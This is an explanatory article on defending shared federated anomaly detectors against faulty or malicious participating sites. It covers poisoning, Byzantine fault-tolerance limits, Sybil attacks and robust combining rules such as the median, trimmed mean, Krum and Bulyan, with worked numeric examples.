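# Protecting shared anomaly-detection models against faulty or malicious participating sites

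## Shared anomaly detectors and the ways a participating site can fail

An anomaly detector is a model of normal behaviour that raises an alarm when an observation departs too far from it. Security teams use these detectors to find intrusions in network traffic, and banks use them to find card fraud. Several organisations can train one detector together. Each keeps its records private and sends only summaries or model updates to a central party, which combines them into a shared model. The other participants cannot check the private records, and a single participant that sends false values, through a fault or on purpose, can change the detector for everyone.

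Here, a site is a participating organisation, gateway or machine, and the aggregator is the party or program that combines the sites' contributions. In the literature, sites are called clients, workers or participants, and the aggregator is called a server or coordinator.

### What a detector learns

*Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (Agrawal, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the two main forms of intrusion detection. A signature-based system compares activity with a library of known attacks and misses any attack that isn't in the library. An anomaly-based system models normal behaviour and treats departures from the model's predictions as suspicious, so it can catch new attacks. It also raises false alarms, because a complete model of normal behaviour in a large and changing system is very hard to build, and any harmless activity the model omits looks like an attack.

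*DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector of this type for household devices such as cameras and smart plugs. A home gateway turns each network packet into a symbol based on seven characteristics, including its direction, length and protocol. A neural network then estimates each symbol's probability from the 20 symbols before it. A packet counts as anomalous if its probability is below 0.01, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half of the packets in a window of 250 are anomalous. It uses a window because harmless traffic also contains occasional anomalous packets.

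Many other detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record and then tries to rebuild it. Laridi, Palmer and Tam (2024), in *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding*, trained theirs on normal records only, so that it would rebuild familiar records well and unfamiliar ones badly. The rebuilding error is used as an anomaly score, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm. In both designs, an attacker can target the model's parameters, which determine how suspicious an event looks, and the threshold, which determines how suspicious it must look to raise an alarm.

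### Why sites train together

Anomalies are rare. In the card-fraud data that Laridi and colleagues used, about one payment in 580 is anomalous (492 of 284,807). Harmless behaviour can be rare too. A household sensor sends little more than status reports and responses to occasional commands, so a single gateway may take a long time to observe everything the device normally does.

Training a shared detector across several sites shortens the time each site must spend collecting traffic. In an example with two models of smart plug, Nguyen and colleagues found that the detector needed less than 25 hours of traffic before its false alarms disappeared, or about 2.5 hours from each of ten gateways. When they raised the number of gateways from 2 to 15 in another experiment, the false-alarm rate fell by 21 percentage points, to zero, and the detection rate fell by only about 3 points. The set-up was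 favourable, however, because the researchers simulated the gateways by giving each a random portion of one data set, so the sites differed only by chance. Real sites differ more. Mármol Campos, Fernández Saura and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Internet of Things*, point out that some devices on a network may have traffic from several kinds of attack while others have only normal traffic.

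The sites could also pool their logs in one place, which would make the detector slightly better. Nguyen and colleagues detected 95.60 per cent of attack windows when they trained on the whole data set centrally, and 94.07 per cent when they divided the same data among 15 gateways. The obstacle is confidentiality. Mármol Campos and colleagues note that an attacker could infer a person's daily habits from the traffic of a wearable device, and a company may have its own reasons to keep network traffic from third parties.

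### One round of federated averaging

In federated learning, sites keep their training data and share only model updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues designed the standard procedure, federated averaging, at Google for mobile phones and described it in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One round works as follows.

1. The aggregator chooses the sites that will take part and sends each of them the current model. With millions of phones it picks a small random fraction; with ten companies it would normally use all ten.
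2. Each site trains that model on its own data. It splits the data into small batches and, after each batch, shifts the parameters a short distance in the direction that reduces the model's error. It may go through its data several times.
3. Each site sends its new parameters back.
4. The aggregator averages the returned parameters, giving each site a weight in proportion to the number of records it trained on.
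5. The average becomes the current model, and the next round starts from it.

In symbols, if site i returns parameters Wᵢ after training on sᵢ records, and s is the total number of records at all n sites, the new model is

G = (s₁W₁ + s₂W₂ + … + sₙWₙ) / s.

A site with 9,000 of 10,000 records thus has nine times the influence of a site with the other 1,000. In most of their tests with several gateways, Nguyen and colleagues trained the model for three rounds, and each gateway went through its data 17 times per round. Each gateway then used the finished model to monitor its own network.

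The procedure assumes that the sites are honest. McMahan and colleagues listed clients that never respond or send corrupted updates among the practical issues beyond the scope of their work. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that no gateway is compromised, reasoning that a home with a compromised gateway has already lost its protection. That is reasonable for one home, but it ignores the other homes, which receive a model containing the compromised gateway's update. The weights can also depend on figures that the aggregator trusts the sites to report accurately. In the scheme of Laridi and colleagues, each site sends the aggregator its record count and the mean and variance of its errors, so a site could gain influence by overstating the count while reporting an ordinary mean and variance.

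### Ten thresholds and one false report

A simple example shows the weakness. Suppose ten sites score events on the same scale, and each reports the threshold above which it would raise an alarm. The reports are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 14. The site that reports 14 is honest, but its normal activity is more varied than that of the others. The aggregator sets the shared threshold at the unweighted mean, which is 6.

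If one of the sites at 4 reports 404 instead, the mean becomes 46, and an attack that scores 40 goes undetected at every site. An unprotected average therefore cannot tolerate even one false report.

The lying site can also choose the mean. The other nine reports add up to 56, so to get a mean of U the site reports 10U − 56, which is 404 for U = 46. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the same for updates with any number of parameters and for any weighted sum in which every site has a non-zero weight. They assume that the lying site knows what the others have sent. Without that knowledge, the site can still move the mean a long way, but not to an exact value.

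If the same site had sent no report, the mean of the nine remaining reports would have been 6.2. The group would have lost that site's information, but the threshold would have moved by only 0.2, compared with 40 for the false report.

A limit on acceptable values helps somewhat. If the aggregator rejects anything outside the range from 0 to 20, the liar can raise the mean to at most 7.6, by reporting 20. In a group of a million sites, the same lie would barely change the mean. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, notes that an attacker who controls a single client may be insignificant among a huge population of phones but have enormous impact among a few organisations. Shared anomaly detectors often involve only a few organisations.

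Discarding extreme reports is difficult because an honest report, like the 14, can also be extreme. Laridi and colleagues review several methods that combine thresholds across sites. One takes a plain average of error statistics, much as in the example. Another, by Sánchez and colleagues, drops every threshold more than 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and then uses the largest that remains. On the ten honest reports, this rule drops the 14 and settles on 6, so the unusual site will see false alarms about its own normal activity. Adding the 404 raises the standard deviation from under 3 to about 120. The rule then drops only the 404, and the shared threshold becomes 14, more than double what it was without the false report. Other combining rules, such as the median, avoid some of these problems but rely on their own assumptions.

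### What an attacker may want

A raised threshold helps an attacker who wants to go undetected, but attackers can have other aims. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), an attack taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes integrity attacks, which push a model towards outputs the attacker wants, from availability attacks, which deny other users timely and reliable service. For a shared detector, this distinction leads to three practical aims for an attacker.

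A malicious site may want the detector to miss one particular attack. It could train the model to treat its own malware's traffic as normal without changing how the model classifies other traffic. A change like this, which affects only inputs the attacker has chosen, is called a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to find by testing because the detector's accuracy on all other traffic stays the same. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that even measuring accuracy at each client may not reveal them.

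An attacker who wants to cause many false alarms needs less precision. Operators stop reading alarms that are nearly always wrong, and the detector then no longer protects them. Even a low false-alarm rate can be a nuisance. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their separate models for each type of device with a single model for all, the rate rose from zero to 0.67 per cent, which they put at around eight alarms a day in their test deployment of 14 devices. An attacker who could raise the rate that far might then carry out a real attack among the ignored alarms. In the ten-site example, this attacker would want a lower threshold, and averaging offers some protection. If the aggregator accepts no negative values, a site whose threshold is 4 can bring the mean down only to 5.6, by reporting 0.

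An attacker's crudest aim is general damage, which means sending updates that make the model worse at everything or keep training from converging. The attacker might be a competitor or a participant who wants the joint project to fail. This damage is easier to notice than a backdoor because any reasonable test will show it, but all the sites are without a working detector until someone repairs the model.

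*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls narrow attacks targeted and broad ones untargeted, and describes the two as a continuum. For example, a backdoor that makes a detector ignore all traffic on one common protocol is so broad that it amounts to general damage.

### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

Poisoning corrupts a model through its training. According to NIST, the first such attacks targeted security tools: software that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training records, and the training program runs as intended on the corrupted data. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly, which in federated learning means sending a false update.

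Data poisoning also produces a false update, so the survey treats it as a special case of model poisoning, and any defence that holds against arbitrary updates also holds against poisoned data. Nobody had shown the converse when the survey appeared. The survey conjectures that model poisoning is strictly stronger, because an attacker who writes the update can ignore the training program, but it reports no known formal statement to that effect. It also notes one advantage of data poisoning, which is that an attacker may be able to feed bad data to many more sites than he could take over.

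Through this second route, an honest site can send a bad update. Nguyen and colleagues assumed that new devices leave the factory free of malware and stay that way long enough for the gateway to learn their normal traffic. If malware is already on a camera when training begins, the gateway learns the malware's traffic as normal and includes it in the update it shares. The harm can depend on small choices in the local software, such as how a detector sets its threshold. Some detectors use the largest error in their validation records. With that rule, a single planted record with a score of 404 would make an honest site report 404, the same number that the dishonest site sent. A threshold set at a percentile of the errors would barely change.

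The two cases look alike to the aggregator, because it receives the update and never the records. But they call for different remedies. Expelling a malicious site solves the problem, while expelling an honest site whose records an intruder has corrupted loses a useful participant and leaves the intruder in its network. The honest site also keeps following the training program, whereas a malicious one can watch how the shared model changes each round and adjust its next update. Researchers are still studying contaminated training records, for example in *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026).

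### Kinds of fault, from silence to collusion

Engineers who build distributed systems classify faults by what a faulty participant can do, whatever the motive. They rank these faults from mild to severe by how much freedom the participant has.

**Silence.** A fail-silent site, such as a gateway that loses power halfway through training, sends either correct values or nothing. Plain federated averaging can handle this without modification by averaging the updates that arrive. Silence can still bias the model if the sites that drop out have something in common. In the ten-site example, losing the site at 14 lowers the mean to 5.1, and the bias grows if unusual sites tend to have unreliable connections.

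**Late or missing messages.** A gateway on a slow link may send a correct update after the round has closed. The aggregator can wait, which delays the new detector for everyone, or go on and treat the update as missing. It also has to decide what value to use in place of a missing message. Blanchard and colleagues have the aggregator use zeros. Their sites send gradients, which are proposed changes to the model, so a zero means no proposed change. But if the aggregator uses zero for a missing alarm threshold, it records a threshold that the site never sent and that would trigger an alarm for nearly everything.

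A site may keep sending reports but send **the same wrong value to all** receivers, even without malice. If a software upgrade makes one site report its threshold in thousandths, its 4 becomes 4,000 and the mean of the ten reports rises above 400, far beyond what the deliberate liar achieved. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* lists such data-preparation bugs among the ordinary failures of federated systems, and notes that the aggregator has trouble finding them because it cannot inspect the data. This is the mildest fault that is not fail-silent, because every receiver gets the same number and can examine it.

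**Different values to different receivers.** This fault requires more than one receiver, so it cannot arise in a single round with a single aggregator. It can occur when sites exchange updates directly, or when the group runs two copies of the aggregator in case one breaks down. Suppose a site reports 4 to one copy and 404 to the other. The first sets the threshold at 6 and the second at 46, so sites that take their model from different copies disagree about what counts as an attack. Neither copy can detect the contradiction from its own ten numbers. The copies have to exchange extra messages to compare what they received, and a faulty party could falsify those messages too.

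**Collusion.** Several faulty sites can coordinate their values to do what none could do alone. Suppose that, instead of averaging, the aggregator adopts the one report with the smallest total squared distance to the others, which is always the report nearest the mean. This works tolerably against a single report of 404, since the rule picks 14, a value from an honest site. Blanchard and colleagues showed how two colluders can defeat it. Suppose both sites at 4 send false reports instead. One reports 404, which is too far from the mean to be selected but pulls the mean away from the honest values. The other reports about 50.7, exactly where the mean then lies, so the rule adopts 50.7 as the shared threshold.

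A Byzantine fault, the most general kind in the theory, includes all of these, because a Byzantine site may send anything to anyone and may collude with others. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) also assumes that the faulty machines know everything about the system. Few real attackers know that much, but the assumption is deliberately pessimistic, since a detector that withstands such sites will also withstand weaker ones. *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) distinguishes Byzantine workers from correct workers that have crashed, which matters when counting how many faulty sites a group can tolerate.

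Aggregators often try to catch false updates by looking for ones that differ from the rest, and papers frequently call this "anomaly detection" too. The term can therefore mean either the purpose of the shared model, which looks for intrusions or fraud at the sites, or a check on the updates that go into a shared model of any kind, including one that sorts photographs. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses the second meaning when it reports that attackers with 10 per cent of the devices planted a backdoor despite "anomaly detectors at the server". "Update filtering" is a clearer name for that check. A reader who sees a high "anomaly detection rate" in a paper on federated learning should first check whether it refers to attacks on a network or bad updates.

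## How many silent or lying sites a group can tolerate

The number of faulty sites a group can tolerate depends on what those sites can do, who receives their messages, and whether the messages arrive on time. Below, n is the number of sites and f is the number that are faulty. The limits come from work on aircraft computers and replicated servers between 1980 and 1999. In those systems, all healthy machines perform the same calculation and should get the same answer. Sites that train a shared detector have different records, so their honest reports differ. The limits are therefore upper bounds for a shared detector, and the practical limit may be lower.

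### When faulty sites only fall silent

If a faulty site can only fall silent, every report that arrives is correct, so the aggregator needs only one. A group of n sites can therefore tolerate f silent ones if n is at least f + 1, which means a group of ten can tolerate nine. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, gives this limit for fail-stop machines, which halt when they fail and let other machines detect that they have halted.

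"Correct" here means only that the surviving site computed its report honestly. If that site is the one with a threshold of 14 in the earlier example, the other nine get a threshold that suits none of them. Schneider's machines avoid this problem because they are copies of one another, so any survivor can stand in for the rest.

### When faulty sites lie to a trusted aggregator

A false report does more harm than a missing one because it also cancels out an honest report. Suppose ten identical sites should all report 5, but five of them report 404. The aggregator would receive the same ten numbers if the right answer were 404 and the other five sites were lying, so it cannot determine which value is correct. If only four sites lie, the six honest reports win a majority vote. A group of n sites can therefore tolerate f liars only if n > 2f, which Schneider states as a minimum of 2f + 1 machines.

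A vote works only if honest reports match. When they differ, the aggregator can instead take the median, the middle value of the sorted reports. Suppose that, of the ten thresholds in the earlier example (4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 14), both sites at 4 and two of the sites at 5 report 404. The median rises from 5 to 10, which is still within the range of the six honest reports. If a third site at 5 also reports 404, the median rises to 209. Four lying sites could double the threshold only because one honest site reported 14, so differences between honest sites lower the number of lying sites a group can tolerate in practice.

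The limit also assumes that the aggregator has no information except the reports. An aggregator with reliable test records of its own might be able to identify an honest minority.

### When there is no trusted aggregator

Organisations that cannot agree on an aggregator could send their reports directly to one another and each combine them. To end up with one shared model, all honest sites need the same list of reports, and the list must contain each honest site's true report. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) calls this interactive consistency. A faulty site can threaten it by sending different reports to different sites and by misquoting what others told it. Pease and colleagues proved that, if nothing prevents such misquoting, interactive consistency is possible only when fewer than a third of the sites are faulty (n > 3f). In a later note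 on the paper, Lamport recalls that people had generally assumed three machines were enough to tolerate one fault.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) explains the result with a story. A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or retreat, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his. The lieutenants can tell each other what they heard but cannot prove it.

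Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second claims to have heard "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he has to act the same way in both. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant must attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore split two loyal lieutenants by giving them different orders. Pease and colleagues proved that no number of extra message rounds can prevent this.

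The argument extends to larger groups. Suppose nine sites had a method that tolerated three liars. Three parties could then use it by each acting as three sites. The method would tolerate one lying party, because that party would control only three of the nine sites. The three parties would then have solved a problem that has no solution. The same reasoning rules out any larger group in which a third or more of the sites may be faulty.

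Lamport and colleagues showed that approximate agreement, which might be enough for numeric thresholds, is no easier to reach than exact agreement. In their version, the commander sets a time of attack. Loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of each other and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he set. If three generals could do this, the commander could use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with a time of 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Because their times would be within ten minutes of each other, two loyal lieutenants would always choose the same order, which is the result already shown to be impossible.

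Four sites can tolerate one liar. Each site sends its report to the other three, then tells each of them what the other two sent it. Every site now has three accounts of each other site's report. It accepts the majority version, or records the report as missing if all three accounts differ. Suppose the liar reports 4, 50 and 404 to the three honest sites. They pass these numbers on truthfully, so all three see the same mismatched set and record the report as missing. If the liar instead misquotes an honest site, the other two honest sites each still have two true accounts of that site's report, so they accept the true version.

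The method also works for larger groups, but it can require many messages. In the version by Lamport and colleagues, sharing one site's report can take up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) messages. With ten sites and three liars, this is 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages, or 30,240 for all ten reports. The sites would have to repeat the exchange in every round of training. Lamport and colleagues note that combining messages would reduce the number.

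### What signatures change

A digital signature, a code that only the sender can produce and anyone can check, prevents a liar from misquoting other sites. If the commander signs his orders, each lieutenant can show the other exactly what he received. Two conflicting orders with the commander's signature prove he is a traitor, and both lieutenants can then follow a fixed rule, such as retreating. Lamport and colleagues proved that when messages carry signatures and arrive on time, honest parties can agree on what any one sender reported, however many of the others are faulty.

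But a site can sign a false report about its own data, and the honest sites will all agree on it. Honest reports must outnumber false ones when the sites combine the list, so n > 2f applies again. This is presumably why Lamport's note gives 2f + 1 machines as enough when signatures are available, although the proof about a single sender's report covers any number of faulty machines. For ten sites, signatures raise the limit from three liars to four, the same as with a trusted aggregator.

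The proof depends on timing, because each site must know when to stop waiting for messages. Lamport and colleagues assume a maximum delivery time and clocks that agree to within a known error. To find how long to wait, a site adds the maximum delivery time to the clock error and multiplies the result by the largest number of signatures a message can carry. To tolerate four liars, it has to allow for five signatures, so if delivery takes at most a minute and the clocks agree to within a second, it waits 305 seconds.

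### When a slow site looks like a silent one

Messages sent over the internet have no guaranteed maximum delivery time. If f of the n sites are faulty and may never reply, an aggregator that waits for more than n − f replies could wait forever, so it must be able to proceed with n − f. But the f missing sites may be honest ones with slow connections, in which case all f faulty sites are among those that replied. The aggregator then has n − 2f honest replies and f false ones. The honest replies are a majority only if n − 2f > f, which means n > 3f. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) uses this argument for servers that keep copies of the same data.

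With ten sites, at most three of them lying, the aggregator can go ahead after seven replies, at least four of which are honest. If four sites may be lying, it has to go ahead after six replies, and only two of those may be honest. Signatures do not help, because they cannot make the missing honest reports arrive sooner. Castro and Liskov's servers sign their messages and still need 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones.

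Castro and Liskov warn against relying on every honest site to meet the aggregator's deadline, because an attacker can generally delay an honest machine more easily than take it over. If four of ten sites are lying, an attacker can remove the honest majority by delaying just two honest sites, since four of the eight reports that arrive on time will be false.

Delay also makes silent faults harder to tolerate when several machines must keep identical copies of a model. For Paxos and Raft, two widely used methods for keeping copies identical, University of Utah course slides give a minimum of 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f that fall silent. In a smaller group, two halves that lost contact could each continue as if the other had stopped, and end up with different models. Requiring more than half of the machines to approve every change prevents this, because any two majorities share at least one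 machine.

For ten sites, the limits are as follows.

| What faulty sites do | Who combines the reports | Timing | Requirement | Faulty sites tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall silent | Trusted aggregator | Any | n ≥ f + 1 | 9 |
| Send false values | Trusted aggregator | Replies arrive on time | n > 2f | 4 |
| Send false values | Each site, with signed messages | Messages arrive on time | n > 2f | 4 |
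| Send false values | Trusted aggregator | Slow sites look silent | n > 3f | 3 |
| Send false values | Each site, with unsigned messages | Messages arrive on time | n > 3f | 3 |

The number of silent or lying sites a group can tolerate rises in steps as the group grows. Where n > 3f applies, a group needs at least ten sites to tolerate three liars and thirteen to tolerate four, so adding an eleventh or twelfth site does not raise the limit.

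### What each kind of fault costs

A real group may have some silent sites and some lying ones at the same time. Thambidurai and Park (1988), in *Interactive consistency with multiple failure modes*, gave a limit for such mixtures when sites exchange reports directly:

n > 2a + 2s + b + r.

Here a is the number of sites that send different wrong values to different receivers, and s is the number that send the same wrong value to everyone. The number b counts sites whose faults every receiver can detect, because nothing arrives or the value fails a basic check. The number of rounds in which sites relay the values they received is r, which must be at least a.

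The formula shows why a group needs more sites to tolerate a lying site than a silent one. Each silent site adds one to the right-hand side, since the others leave it out of the vote. A site that sends the same wrong value to everyone adds two, because the group also needs an honest site to outvote it. A site that sends different values to different receivers adds three, because it also requires another round of relaying. If all the faults are of one kind and r is as small as possible, the formula gives the earlier limits of n > f, n > 2f or n > 3f.

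A group can tolerate more faulty sites if it knows the mix of fault types. With ten sites and one relay round, 2a + 2s + b can be as high as 8, so the group could tolerate one site that sends different values to different receivers (a = 1), two that send the same wrong value to all (s = 2), and two silent ones (b = 2). That is five faulty sites, compared with three if the group has to assume that any faulty site might send different values to different receivers.

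*A Formally Verified Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model* (Lincoln and Rushby, 1993) gives similar figures for six machines with one relay round. The usual analysis of the generals' method allows only one fault of any kind in such a group. Under the mixed limit, the group can tolerate one machine that sends conflicting values plus two silent ones. Alternatively, it can tolerate two machines that send the same wrong value to everyone, or five faulty machines if all are silent.

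Simple checks can reduce how much a fault adds to the right-hand side. In the earlier example, a site reported 4,000 after a software upgrade. That mistake adds two if the other sites accept the value, but only one if every site rejects thresholds above 20. A deliberate liar can still avoid rejection by staying within the limit. A fault can also add more than it first appears to. If a site crashes halfway through sending its report, some receivers have a value and others have nothing, so Lincoln and Rushby count it among the sites that send different values to different receivers.

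Thambidurai and Park proposed an algorithm to reach this limit, but Lincoln and Rushby found a flaw in it when they tried to verify it with a computer proof checker. The algorithm fails, for example, in a group of five where the sender is silent and one receiver is lying. The three honest receivers tell one another that nothing arrived, while the liar sends each of them a different invented value. The algorithm discards error reports before the vote, so each honest receiver is left with only the liar's value and all three disagree, a failure that adding honest sites does not prevent.

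In the corrected algorithm, a site treats "I received nothing from you" differently from "you told me that you received nothing", and counts the second as a vote. Lincoln and Rushby first tried several other repairs, whose proofs were convincing but wrong. Their final version achieves the original limit, and its proof passed the computer check. Lamport and colleagues had warned in 1982 that informal reasoning about algorithms of this type is especially prone to error, so a group that designs its own protocol should not rely on such reasoning alone.

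### What the counts take for granted

All these limits count sites, so they mean little if one party can pose as several. This is called a Sybil attack, after Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Suppose a group has nine honest sites and one dishonest party. If the dishonest party registers under four names, it makes up 4 of 13 sites, which is within the n > 3f limit. A fifth name breaks that limit, and with nine names the honest sites no longer have a majority.

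Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, the authority must make sure that each party has exactly one identity, which in practice takes manual or in-person checks, and must find and cancel lost or stolen identities. This is fairly easy for ten banks that already know one another, but would be much harder for a service that accepts any household gateway.

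The limits also don't show how likely it is that more than f sites will fail. A group usually chooses f by estimating how often a single site fails and treating the failures as independent. If each of ten sites has a 1 per cent chance of failing, the chance that four or more fail independently is about two in a million. But if a shared software update has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking all ten at once, the risk is about 500 times higher. Li and Mazières (2007), in *Beyond One-third Faulty Replicas in Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems*, point out that traditional methods offer no guarantees at all once more than f sites fail, and propose a design that limits the damage.

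Using different software at each site should reduce shared failures, but the sites' failures may still not be independent. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 versions of one program that programmers wrote separately from the same specification. Ganssle, an engineer, reports on his blog that each version went through a million automated tests and that many failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level, though only for the program they studied. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest in the approach because language models have made extra versions easier to write. If one model writes all the versions, those versions may well share its mistakes.

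Castro and Liskov recommend giving each machine its own operating system, administrator and root password, as well as different software. These precautions do not protect the training data. One batch of infected cameras could corrupt the updates of many gateways at once, whatever software the gateways run.

When a single aggregator combines the reports, the limits assume it is honest. As Schneider points out, a service on one machine is only as fault-tolerant as that machine. An attacker who takes over the aggregator can send out any model, even if all ten sites are honest. To guard against this, the group can run several copies of the aggregator. Under Castro and Liskov's method, four copies can tolerate one bad copy. A site accepts a model once two copies have sent it the same model, since at least one of the two must be honest.

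The copies must start from the same state and perform exactly the same calculations, so they would also have to make the same "random" choice of sites in each round. The extra work need not slow the system much. Castro and Liskov built a file service this way and found it only 3 per cent slower than a standard one.

Extra copies of the aggregator do not protect the model from lying sites. Castro and Liskov's method makes all honest copies process the same requests in the same order. This includes requests from faulty users, who can still write garbage to a shared file. In a shared detector, the copies would combine the same false updates, so the group still needs enough honest sites and a rule that limits the effect of the others. Each extra copy also receives the sites' updates and could leak them, a risk the method does not address.

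## Robust combining rules and what their proofs assume

A single site can move an average by any amount. A robust combining rule limits how far a minority of faulty sites can move the shared model, and researchers have proved such limits for several rules. Each proof assumes that at most a certain number of sites are faulty and that honest sites send similar updates. Real sites have different records, so the similarity assumption often fails.

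### Medians and trimmed means

The simplest protection is to replace the average with the coordinate-wise median. An update contains one number for each model parameter, and the aggregator takes the median of each parameter separately. In the ten-site example, the honest thresholds are 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 14, and their median is 5. If a site at 4 reports 404 instead, the two middle values become 5 and 6, so the median rises to 5.5, whereas the mean rose to 46.

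A trimmed mean discards the same number of values from each end of the sorted list and averages the rest. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) defines it for whole updates, again one parameter at a time. With one value cut at each end, the ten honest reports give 5.25, and the list with the 404 gives 6.5. The 404 is cut, but the result still rises, mainly because the honest 14, which would otherwise have been cut, is now included in the average.

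Both rules keep the result within the range of the honest reports if fewer than half of the sites are faulty. For the trimmed mean, the aggregator must also cut at least f values from each end. Any false value that remains then has an honest value at or above it and another at or below it.

Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the aggregator to guess f in advance. A low guess removes the protection. For example, if both sites with a value of 4 report 404 instead and the aggregator still cuts only one value from each end, the trimmed mean is 56.4. A high guess is safer but discards more honest reports.

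When all honest sites draw their records from the same source, more data weakens the attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gives the error of a model trained with each rule. If each of n sites has r records, the error with the trimmed mean is, apart from constants and logarithms,

(f/n)/√r + 1/√(rn).

Only the first term comes from faulty sites, and quadrupling the records per site would halve it. The median adds a 1/r term, but its proof needs weaker assumptions about the data.

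### Rules that compare whole updates

A rule that treats each parameter separately can produce a combined update that resembles no site's update. If three sites send the updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model does not change, although every site proposed a change.

The geometric median avoids this by treating each update as a single point. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the updates, which here is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. The rule does not square the distances, so a distant update pulls the result no harder than a near one. The geometric median's error stays bounded if fewer than half of the sites are faulty. With one parameter, it is the ordinary median, so the ten thresholds again give 5 without the false report and 5.5 with it.

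Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, adopts the update of a single site. It works as follows.

1. The aggregator sets f, the number of faulty sites it wants to tolerate.
2. For each update, it finds the n − f − 2 closest other updates.
3. It adds up the squared distances to those updates, which gives a score.
4. It adopts the update with the lowest score.

With ten sites and f = 1, each score uses the seven closest reports. A site at 5 has three others at the same value and at least four one unit away, so it scores 4. A site at 6 scores 8, and the site at 14 scores 516. Krum therefore selects 5, and still does when one of the sites at 4 reports 404 instead.

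Krum also defeats the two colluders from the earlier example, who reported 404 and 50.7. With f = 2, Krum scores each report against only the six closest to it, so the 404 no longer makes the 50.7 more likely to be chosen. The 50.7 scores about 11,500, while a report of 5 scores 3.

Blanchard and colleagues also considered checking every subset of n − f updates and using the one with the smallest spread, but rejected this as too slow. Ten sites with three faulty give only 120 subsets, so a small group could check them all, but a hundred sites with 30 faulty give about 3 × 10²⁵.

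Krum's original proof requires n > 2f + 2, so ten sites can tolerate three faulty ones. The guarantee concerns the direction in which the model moves. Let g be the true gradient, and let D be the typical distance between an honest site's gradient and g. On average, Krum's choice then points within an angle α of g, where

sin α = ηD/‖g‖.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of g, and η depends on n and f. For ten sites, η is 4.8 with one faulty site and 9.1 with three, so the guarantee applies only if D is less than about a fifth of ‖g‖ in the first case and a ninth in the second. Sites can reduce D by using more records for each gradient. But ‖g‖ shrinks towards zero as training approaches the best model, so the guarantee eventually stops applying. The proof also assumes that honest gradients are independent draws from one distribution.

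Adopting one update ignores the information in the others, so MultiKrum averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With f = 1 and m = 9, it drops the false report of 404 and averages the other nine to get 6.2, the same mean the group would have had if the lying site had reported nothing. Without an attack, it drops the honest report of 14 and gets 5.1.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault proposed another rule, Bulyan, in 2018, because an attacker can hide a large change in an update with many parameters. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest sites typically differ from their average by 0.01 in each. An honest update is then at a distance of about 10 from the average. A faulty site can match the honest average in every parameter except one, and shift that one by 10, a thousand times the usual difference. Its update will be about as close to the honest updates as they are to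 one another, so Krum may well accept it.

Bulyan runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select a set of updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the selected values closest to their median, which excludes the single large shift. According to *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), Bulyan needs n ≥ 4f + 3, so ten sites can tolerate only one faulty site, and eleven can tolerate two. Bulyan selects n − 2f − 2 updates in that paper, but n − 2f in *FedGraM* (2025). With the smaller number, the aggregator selects six of the ten thresholds and averages four, and the result is 5 with or without the 404.

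### Comparing the guarantees

Since 2023, researchers have compared rules by a robustness coefficient, κ. The rule's output must satisfy

(distance from the honest average)² ≤ κ × (variance of the honest updates)

for every possible set of honest and false updates. If κ is 1, the output can be as far from the honest average as one standard deviation of the honest updates.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, defined the smallest value of κ that works for a given rule and showed that it is at least f/(n − 2f) for any rule. They also tightened the bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that MultiKrum, which practitioners had long preferred to Krum, is robust. Their proofs need only n > 2f and use a version of the score that counts one more neighbour than the original.

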